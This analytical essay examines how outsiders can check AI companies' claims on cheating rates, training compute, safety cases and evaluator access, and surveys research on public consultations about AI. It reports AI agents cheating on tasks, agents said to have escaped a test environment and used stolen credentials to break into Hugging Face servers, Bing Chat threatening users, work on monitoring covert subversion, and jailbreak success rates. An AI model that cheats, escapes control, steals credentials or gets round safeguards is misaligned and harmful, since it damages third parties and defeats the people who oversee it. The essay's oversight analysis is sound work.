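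Five runs of each of the 25 scenarios would make 125 runs, and one run is 0.8 per cent of that total. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* lists a score of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which no whole number of runs out of 125 gives, so some scenarios presumably had several variants. Repeating a scenario adds less information if its runs tend to end the same way. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to 25 trials, and a model that never cheated in 25 trials could still have a true cheating rate of about 11 per cent.

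Chance cannot explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs. It might explain the gap between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent, because with 125 runs each, two models equally likely to cheat would differ by about that much roughly one time in five. A respondent who cited the tracker to argue that one leading company's agents are safer than another's would need to know the number of runs and how much the results varied between scenarios.

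Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. As a result, most readers cannot inspect the scenarios or decide for themselves what counts as cheating. They have to trust Gray Swan instead of the developer, which is probably an improvement because Gray Swan does not make the models it ranks highest.

### Training compute

A compute figure looks easier to verify because it is one number with an agreed definition. A developer might tell a regulator that its model falls below a threshold, or that a proposed threshold would catch dozens of harmless models. An outsider could confirm the figure from records of which chips ran, for how long and how efficiently, or, for a language model, calculate it from the number of parameters and training tokens. The developer holds this information, and a cloud company may hold some of it if the developer rented its chips. Anthropic's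 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive material that the company cannot share publicly.

Without the records, an outsider can multiply four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips sit idle while data moves between them and sometimes break down. If a company trains a model for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second (roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at the 16-bit precision common in training), and utilisation is 35 per cent, the total is about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. A 60-day run on 20,000 of the same chips at 30 per cent utilisation would total about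 3 × 10²⁵.

California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ operations, so it would cover the larger run but not the smaller one. Suppose an outsider knows the chip type and can narrow the utilisation and length of the run to the two cases above, but has heard only rumours about the number of chips.

| Chips | Utilisation | Days | Training compute | Position against 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
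| 20,000 | 30% | 60 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| 20,000 | 35% | 90 | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| 37,000 | 35% | 90 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | On the line |
| 64,000 | 30% | 60 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | On the line |
| 100,000 | 30% | 60 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | Above |
| 100,000 | 35% | 90 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | Above |

With 20,000 chips the model falls below the threshold in either case, and with 100,000 it falls above. An outsider who cannot narrow the chip count beyond that range cannot tell whether the law applies, however carefully she estimates everything else. A photograph of the data centre would not show how many chips trained the model, because a company can divide its chips among several projects.

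Whether a model crosses the compute threshold can also depend on what counts as training. The California law includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards the model for good results) along with the original run. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning would cross the threshold during reinforcement learning, possibly months after outsiders had made their estimates.

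Similar uncertainty makes it hard to decide where a threshold should go. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* proposed raising the EU's systemic-risk threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The model from the run with 20,000 chips would then no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. To judge the proposal, a respondent would want to know how many models fall between the two figures and who makes them, but developers seldom publish the numbers needed to work this out.

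Independent researchers can estimate many compute figures themselves. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, maintains a public database of training compute for hundreds of models. It bases its estimates on what developers disclose about hardware, training time, model size and data, and attaches a confidence level to them. It also uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the capacity of large data centres. Anyone can inspect and challenge the assumptions behind these figures, which is not possible with most company statements.

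Such an estimate is less useful the closer a model is to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the estimate is 10²⁷, the true figure is at least 3 × 10²⁶, which is clearly above the threshold. If the estimate is 1.5 × 10²⁶, the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10²⁵ to 4.5 × 10²⁶. Outsiders can therefore classify most models correctly, but they cannot reliably classify those near the threshold. A developer that wants to avoid the duties attached to a threshold has a reason to train models in that range.

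### Safety cases

The claim in a safety case might be that a company's staff can safely use a new model in their own work. The argument gives the reasons why certain findings would together justify this claim, and the evidence is the record of those findings. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examine whether its models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, which illustrate what a safety case needs and who holds it.

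| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What an outsider could establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, reward records, changes made during training | Very little |
| Strong tests do not bring subversion out | Test set-ups and full transcripts | Whether the released model subverts oversight in the outsider's own tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during use inside the company | Logs of staff use and the behaviour that monitors flagged | Nothing, unless an incident affects someone else |
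| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Results from planted attempts | How monitors perform on models that researchers can obtain |

If a company publishes its safety case but redacts the evidence, a reader can still examine the argument. She might notice that nobody has considered what the model would do with internet access, or that a conclusion about next year's models rests on tests of this year's. But she cannot judge whether the claims are true.

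Removing even one number from a published text can leave readers unable to tell how large a risk is. Suppose the text states that a monitor caught a certain share of planted attempts at subversion, but the share has been removed. If the share was 99 per cent, a model making ten independent attempts would have about a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the share was 60 per cent, the chance would be over 99 per cent.

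Companies have good reasons to redact some material. Anthropic points out that some of its safety information could help malicious actors. Instructions for getting around a bioweapons safeguard are an obvious example. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many relevant details are legitimately confidential and concludes that publishing more cannot by itself close the gap. It proposes audits by outsiders with secure access to confidential material, at four levels of assurance, from time-limited system audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. It also finds that even the best current third-party assessments lack features that are standard in older industries.

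Besides secrecy, a lack of evidence can also prevent outsiders from checking a company's claims. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that several properties that help people monitor AI agents are weakening, some of them faster than it had expected. It based this finding on tests of leading models before their release. Developers commonly use one AI model to check another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them, as the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. If such monitoring catches less, the company will also find it harder to support the claim about detectable reasoning. Even an outsider with full access to the company's files could then be unable to check that claim.

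### Access on the company's terms

Some outsiders see much more than the public does because companies give them access. The AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after release and works closely with developers to strengthen their safeguards, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Several companies have given outside organisations early access, which Apollo Research (2026) described as voluntary. A company can restrict or end that access unless a law gives public bodies the power to demand it.

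In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks for evaluators with no financial stake in the results, several organisations with different expertise, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation, and the same access as senior staff who do comparable work. Some signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from these terms, but the list also includes Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, academics who disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is.

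The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. Reuters' sources said compromise is hard because the information a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

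Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, now have Anthropic equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms vary considerably between evaluators.

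| Evaluator and company | Subject | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | A narrowly defined review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
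| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Covert subversion by models; six people for four months | Selected models, data and records | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, tests and results | No public results on models used only inside the company |

METR's terms at Anthropic come close to what the AI Evaluator Forum asked for. But they exclude model architecture, which may include the number of parameters, and in that case even METR would have to take on trust any compute figure based on that number. At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the four evaluators good choices, but argues that the agreements fall short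 of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The projects are short, the evaluators can talk only to certain staff and cannot read internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans a longer, broader assessment with Transluce for early 2027.

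Under one of its terms, Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a test, and no log proves it, OpenAI can decline to confirm the claim. Apollo can then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said. This rule keeps mistaken gossip out of reports, though it also gives the company some control over the evidence least likely to appear in documents.

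Such restrictions also limit what evaluators can say in consultations. Reuters saw a contract that lets a laboratory bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without its consent. An evaluator who replies to a request for information may therefore know that another respondent's claim is misleading but be unable to explain why.

Evaluators also depend on companies for access to the systems they study, so an evaluator that loses access to one large developer loses a sizeable part of its field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Some evaluators also depend on money from people connected with the companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 6 per cent of the organisation's 2025 revenue came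 from OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves, had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, and bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

Those figures do not show that Transluce favours anyone. A cynic could expect it to be lenient towards Anthropic, whose staff gave more, or harsh towards Anthropic's rival OpenAI, which Transluce is now assessing. Disclosure at least lets readers look for either bias. Most people with enough money and interest to fund such work made their money in AI, so an evaluator that refused all such money would probably need public funding or have to be much smaller.

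### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely a company's staff can talk to evaluators. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report on its investigation in late August. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on the investigation or on related safety projects.

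Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He said managers told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. A letter from the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for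 working closely with outside safety groups.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. The *Wall Street Journal* had earlier reported that the company accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a spokesperson said there was further misconduct, but the company did not describe it.

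Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from what either side has published. OpenAI has not identified the information or the further breach, and the researchers cannot prove a motive that OpenAI denies. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can sincerely enforce a confidentiality rule and still make staff think that talking to evaluators is dangerous. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them which logs matter and which tests the company abandoned, so their reports would be weaker if employees became less candid, even if evaluators kept every formal right of access.

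Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not pull back entirely, since METR was one of the four organisations that signed agreements in November, but the three former employees regard those agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that evaluators were still negotiating, in the week he left, over small improvements in access that he thought the company had already promised.

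### Checks that need no permission

Outsiders can check a lot without asking permission. Most leading models are on sale to the public, so researchers can test them repeatedly, compare versions and publish the results. Gray Swan has 78 reports on individual models and runs public competitions in which people try to get past the models' safeguards. Its tracker records 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8 per cent, by 4,508 people against 26 models. A company that told a regulator its safeguards were almost unbreakable would have to explain its models' results in such tables.

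Officials can also use published rates to make calculations that a company might leave out. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4 per cent chance of success. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 76 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because some methods always fail and a method that works once will often work again. But an attacker who can learn from failures may have a better chance than this.

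People can still draw broader conclusions from a public test than it supports. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns against concluding from a high score on mathematical olympiad problems that a system reasons as well as a human expert in mathematics. Safety benchmarks have a similar weakness. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research by Ren and colleagues, who found that many tests of harmlessness mostly measured a model's general ability. A respondent who quotes such a benchmark accurately could still mislead an official about safety.

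Tests on released products do not cover models that a company uses only internally, the training that produced a behaviour, or incidents that nobody outside noticed. In 2023 users found that Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened them, and many recorded it. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on the technical and organisational choices that led to this, so outsiders could establish what the chatbot did but only speculate about why. An official deciding which training practices to regulate needs information about the causes more than about the behaviour itself.

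Academics, who might supply independent judgement, often have ties to industry too. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article calling for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy had for-profit affiliations that the article did not mention. Its authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming the companies. An official reading the article in a consultation would probably want to know about these ties, even though they do not make its argument wrong.

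Casper and colleagues argue that if officials refuse to act until they have strong evidence of harm, and companies hold most of the evidence, then companies can delay regulation by publishing little. They want early rules to focus on producing information, for example by requiring companies to document risks and report incidents. Someone worried about needless regulation could object that regulators could use their own ignorance to justify almost any demand for documents, and that small developers would struggle most with the paperwork. This objection is weaker against narrow requests, because a developer that already knows how many trials it ran, or how many chips it used, can tell a regulator with little effort.

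## Who writes in and what they submit

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, but they are not required to include it in written comments. Researchers have examined several AI consultations by sorting the replies, counting their sources and comparing what different groups asked for. Companies were not a majority of respondents in any of these consultations, but this offers limited reassurance because researchers and officials both discard or compress much of what people send.

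### Sources cited in American comments

Tran and colleagues studied 40 US dockets, all of which had led to some official response, such as guidance or a report. After filtering, they kept 2,664 comments and used a language model to extract about 26,500 citations, which they sorted into websites, research articles, government documents and legal texts. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 against hand-marked citations, on a scale where 1 means no missed or false citations.

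Longer comments contain more citations, so a raw count would mostly reflect which groups write longer comments. Tran and colleagues therefore estimated how many sources each group would cite in a comment of the same typical length.

| Group | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 |
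| Trade associations | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 9.6 | about 8 |

Universities cited research at plausibly between about 4.6 and 14.6 times the rate of businesses, an imprecise estimate but a large gap even at the low end. Trade associations cited legal texts at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suspect that firms rely on informal sources while the associations that represent them make the legal case.

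These results support Tran and colleagues' doubts about information capture in one respect, since companies do not seem to be overwhelming officials with research papers. But Wagner's theory is about the total volume of material, and the comparison holds length constant. In Tran and colleagues' regression, doubling the length of a comment multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4 (2^1.26), so a company that writes twice as much as a university cites about as many sources and gives the agency twice as much to read. They also excluded every attachment after the first, where a company trying to overwhelm an agency might put its material. But only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, so few commenters can have been doing this.

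The counts miss unpublished test data and can make a detailed source seem less substantial than it is. The "website" category includes newspaper articles, company blog posts and technical reports, so a developer's detailed account of its own model could count as an informal source. A company can also claim without evidence that a rule would drive its research abroad, and an official may believe the claim because of who made it.

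Tran and colleagues also assign roles to the groups, using a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the options towards a preferred policy, while an honest broker uses it to widen them. Tran and colleagues regard businesses as issue advocates and civil society groups, which cite every kind of source heavily, as honest brokers. This seems too generous to civil society, because a campaign group can cite court rulings, journal articles and government reports that all support the same ban. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look at how commenters used their sources, so they cannot tell whether any commenter presented evidence against their own position. They also classified organisations by their main activity, so a think tank funded mainly by company donations could count as civil society.

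Tran and colleagues' figures on self-citation can help an official see whose evidence she is relying on. More than half of the 779 commenters they examined cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them produced about 55 per cent of all such citations. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64 per cent were preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities. These shares are based on few citations (117 for businesses), and Tran and colleagues present the pattern only as something to study further.

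The filters affect the picture of who takes part much more than the comparison of citations. Most of the 10,452 comments that Tran and colleagues dropped for being under two pages came from individuals, and the rest averaged 184 words. Earlier research found that such comments rarely contain much substance. Including them would hardly change the citation gap between businesses and universities, but businesses would no longer be the largest group. One of the regression tables lists only 26 dockets for all 2,664 comments, so the other 14 may have had no comments that passed the filters.

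Short or repetitive comments can still be informative. Among the duplicates, Tran and colleagues found a template letter sent by two people, one identifying as an animation artist and the other as the owner of a small business serving the entertainment industry. Both complained that AI companies had trained their systems on creators' work without consent and were now competing for the same clients. A campaign presumably supplied the wording, but both senders were reporting on their own trade.

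### Ten thousand replies to the White House

Most of the 13,698 comments that Tran and colleagues collected probably came from a single request. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked what should go into a national AI Action Plan, and in April it published 10,068 replies. A White House (2025) statement listed academia, industry groups, companies and state, local and tribal governments among those whose views it had sought. It did not mention individuals, who almost certainly wrote most of the replies.

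Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort the replies by type of author and outlook. The model placed 16 in "Big Tech", 249 in "Small Tech" (which includes venture capital firms) and 9,318 in "Civil Society". Large technology companies therefore wrote fewer than two in every thousand replies, but this share is very weak evidence of how much attention officials paid to them.

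The "Civil Society" label covers not only campaign groups but also individuals, universities, governments, trade associations and big companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. Carvão and colleagues base their contrast between industry and civil society mostly on 45 submissions that they chose and read closely, 11 of which came from academia, advocacy groups and think tanks. Because the respondents chose themselves, the replies cannot be a representative snapshot of American opinion, as Carvão and colleagues call them.

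The model discarded another 485 replies as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One commenter asked for data centres in Utah. Another took a position on AI policy, calling AI a scam with no place in America's future. Carvão and colleagues kept 463 other replies that were similarly hostile, many of which described training on copyrighted work as theft. Their filter and Tran and colleagues' two-page minimum had different purposes, but both were likely to remove brief, angry comments from individuals.

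The close reading is best on the divisions within industry. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon emphasised speed and warned against regulation that would slow it. Microsoft and IBM, which sell mostly to other organisations, argued that customers would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and favoured documentation and voluntary standards. (Carvão is a former IBM executive who now invests in startups.) Venture capital firms wanted the least regulation. True Ventures called compulsory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups", and Andreessen Horowitz objected to complex compliance rules that depend on an engineer's mathematics, which could describe a compute threshold. Anthropic was the main exception, since it supported compulsory testing if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical risks to national security.

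The companies disagreed most clearly over open weights, the practice of publishing a model's parameters so that anyone can run it. Meta and IBM argued that openness improves safety because more people can inspect the models, and Meta opposed export controls on them. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some weights. Officials therefore heard from informed opponents, which is when a second expert helps most, according to Krishna and Morgan's model. They heard no such disagreement from industry on state laws. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firms and several trade associations all wanted federal law to override state AI rules, or at least a single national standard. Opposition came from groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation that valued the states' efforts.

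IAPP's *AI in every home* summarises the White House plan, published in July 2025, as having three pillars: accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the plan with the replies using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mainly about the effects of AI on life, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and gave less space to individuals' concerns.

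This suggests, but does not show, that company comments shaped the plan. The request followed an executive order on "removing barriers to American leadership" in AI, so officials had settled the plan's purpose before anyone replied. The plan would probably have covered topics that matter to the private sector even if no company had commented. A topic model also identifies topics rather than positions, so it would classify open weights as an industry concern whether the plan sided with Meta or with Anthropic.

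The comparison is better evidence that individuals had little effect on the plan's contents. Thousands of people raised issues such as copyright and jobs, but the plan dealt mainly with other things. Still, someone could reply that the White House had asked how to promote AI and had no duty to address other subjects.

### Turnout in three countries

The mix of respondents varies too much between consultations for a single figure to describe who takes part. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared an American request on open model weights, an Australian discussion paper on responsible AI and a Colombian consultation on an AI roadmap.

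| | United States, 2024 | Australia, 2023 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 326 | 510 (447 published) | 73 |
| Individuals | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| Companies and trade associations | 12% | 30% | 25% (includes unions) |
| Universities, think tanks and research bodies | 8% | 15% | 58% |
| Time to reply | 5 weeks | 9 weeks | 9 days |

Some of the variation comes from how governments ran the process. Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the announcement. One respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry published the final roadmap six days after the deadline. The roadmap kept the draft's structure and content, but the ministry said citizens had improved it. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked nine main questions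 with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Australia held a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of round tables. It received by far the most submissions relative to its population, roughly 19 per million people compared with one per million in the United States.

Outreach may not be the whole explanation. Australia's consultation coincided with the report of a royal commission on Robodebt, a government scheme that unlawfully used automation to claim debts from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have encouraged people to take part. That would fit the argument that public attention widens participation, but a comparison of three countries whose consultations had different questions and schedules cannot test it.

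Individuals do not always ask for stricter rules. Of the 241 who replied to the NTIA, 81 were anonymous, and this group strongly supported open AI systems. By contrast, many individuals who wrote about the Action Plan wanted AI companies restrained. Many of the people who hear about a consultation on open weights are probably developers who use open-weight models. A high share of individuals therefore does not make a docket representative of the public.

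Aaronson and Moreno set an unreasonable standard when they criticise all three governments because less than 1 per cent of the population responded. One per cent of Americans is more than three million people, and even the Action Plan drew about 0.003 per cent. Their criticism of what happened next is stronger. They rate the governments on a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide, and find that all three informed, consulted and acknowledged respondents but did little to involve them further. The American report did not explain how comments had influenced it. Australia published an interim response that linked particular submissions to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to design AI safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still do not call Australia responsive, because in their view it did not really change policy. A less demanding reader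 might give it some credit, since respondents could at least see what officials had made of their advice.

### What organisations told the European Commission

Documents from the EU allow a more direct comparison of what different groups want. In 2020, before proposing the AI Act, the Commission published a white paper and invited responses to a questionnaire that included ratings from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of the 1,216 submissions, leaving out 460 that did not identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU. About 40 per cent of the remaining respondents were businesses or business associations.

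They averaged each respondent's ratings of six possible harms, such as discrimination and breaches of fundamental rights. They did the same for six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping.

| Group | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
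| Others, including unions and public bodies | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other groups and wanted laxer rules, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology firms wanted about as much regulation as other businesses did. The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. A business's predicted support for requirements fell from 4.4 in the country with the weakest AI industry to 4.1 in the country with the strongest.

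These scores probably understate the conflict. When most groups answer near the top of a five-point scale, differences have little room to appear. A company can also easily agree that human oversight is important, because its costs depend on who must provide the oversight, for which systems, and how anyone will check. Companies can sincerely support regulation in principle and still oppose the rules that would bind them. In June 2023, after the European Parliament had adopted its position on the Act, about 150 business executives signed an open letter calling for laxer rules.

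The questionnaire reduced one advantage of specialists, since anyone can rate the importance of human oversight without having tested a model. But the Commission chose the questions, and the French aerospace and defence company Thales complained that they emphasised concerns more than opportunities. Tallberg and colleagues could not say how well the respondents represented everyone with a stake in the Act, because nobody has a full list of interested groups. They cite earlier work that found participation in EU consultations skewed towards business, especially on technical issues that attract little attention. The white paper was technical but widely discussed, so it may have drawn a more balanced response than the guidelines and standards that followed.

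### What officials do with the replies

Aaronson and Moreno left Canada out of their comparison because its government had not published the comments it received. The government did publish the comments from a later consultation, so outsiders could compare them with what officials reported. In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department, asked the public 26 questions for a new national AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 64,600 responses from over 11,300 participants. The department analysed them with SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool, and used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to identify common themes in the submissions.

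Human reviewers "validated and refined" the analysis, according to the government, as quoted in BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. ISED also said it used the models' wording in the report, partly paraphrased and partly verbatim. It wanted the system to sort at least 90 per cent of responses correctly, but did not publish its prompts or explain how it measured success. All four companies that supplied the models had a commercial interest in Canada's strategy. No one has shown that this interest influenced the summary, but outsiders can do little to rule it out without the prompts.

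The summary listed themes with almost no numbers. It reported that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract and keep AI talent, but not how many did. In *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the technology news site BetaKit tried to supply figures by counting keywords. It found language about economic benefits in 35.6 per cent of entries and about harms in 34.6 per cent. Productivity appeared in 21 per cent and environmental harm in 27 per cent, although the department had listed AI adoption, with its productivity gains, as the second main theme. About 83 per cent of respondents were individuals.

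Keyword counts are crude, since a response saying that ethical worries are exaggerated would count towards harms, and so might one about risk capital. Still, BetaKit described its method publicly, and the government answered the counts only by pointing to its summary and the data file. The minister's office did not comment on how it had weighted the responses.

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist examined the other half of the exercise, the 32 reports from an expert task force that the minister had appointed. ISED had used AI to summarise these as well. Geist asked ChatGPT and Perplexity to identify the reports' main themes and disagreements, then compared the results with the official summary. He found that the experts were much blunter than the summary suggested. Many argued that Canada does excellent research but fails to turn it into businesses, and that the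 government's slowness is partly to blame. The experts also disagreed about regulation, although the summary presented trust and safety as a settled goal. Some wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would burden domestic firms.

His method has an obvious weakness, since he relied on AI summaries to criticise an AI summary. But the expert reports are public, so anyone can check his examples. The views he thinks the government softened include calls for faster deployment and warnings against heavy regulation, which industry would welcome, so his findings don't fit a simple account of industry bias.

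In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) tried to measure what a summary omits. He took the English responses on two of the consultation's eight themes and the official six-sentence summary of each theme. A language model converted every response and summary sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Each response's coverage score was its similarity to the closest of the six summary sentences. For comparison, Mahajan recalculated the scores 2,000 times, each time using six randomly drawn responses in place of the summary.

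| | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Responses analysed | 2,496 | 2,757 |
| Average coverage by the official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage by six random responses | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Participants classed as excluded | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| Group with the highest exclusion | Critics of educational technology, 78.6% | People who distrust technology and its oversight, 88.1% |

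Both official summaries scored worse than a few randomly chosen responses. Mahajan concludes that AI summaries can create a false impression of consensus by leaving out dissent, and he stresses that Canada's process was unusually ambitious and transparent.

Some of Mahajan's figures show less than they appear to. He classed participants as excluded if their coverage score was more than one standard deviation below the average. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent fall below that line, so even an excellent summary would have "excluded" about one participant in six. His comparison of the official summaries with random responses is more meaningful, but it may favour the random responses. Participants tend to write like other participants, so a summary in official prose could score lower because of its style. Each random response could also combine answers to three questions,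 and so cover more ground than one sentence. Based on the spread of random scores that Mahajan reports, the official summaries are about two standard deviations below the average. If those scores follow a bell curve, the summaries would be among the worst few per cent of draws, but he gives odds of less than one in a thousand.

He also reports that about 77 per cent of the education summary's key phrases came from participants, but that the summary included only 13 per cent of the participants' key phrases. He considers this inconsistent with a good-faith attempt to condense the responses. But he extracted 30 key phrases from the summary and 2,272 from the responses, and no six-sentence text could include most of those 2,272, even one written in good faith.

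The differences between groups are harder to dismiss, because the same scoring applied to all of them. In the education theme, nobody who wrote about workforce skills fell below the line, compared with almost four in five critics of educational technology. The ranking of groups stayed the same when Mahajan moved the line, and the same groups did badly with two other language models. He calls it unambiguous that critics lose out, but fewer than 1 per cent of the group he labels sceptical of AI in education fell below the line, while half of the group that favoured building trust through transparency and regulation did. The summaries seem to have served people worst when their views were far from the policy language of the questions, and many of those people were opponents of AI.

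Short responses also scored lower, even after Mahajan adjusted for other features of the text. He has released an open-source tool that lets officials see which groups a draft summary misses and revise it before publication. This check requires the original responses. In the week the report was released, Geist noted that only the experts' papers were public. BetaKit's count and Mahajan's study would not have been possible if the other responses had remained unpublished.

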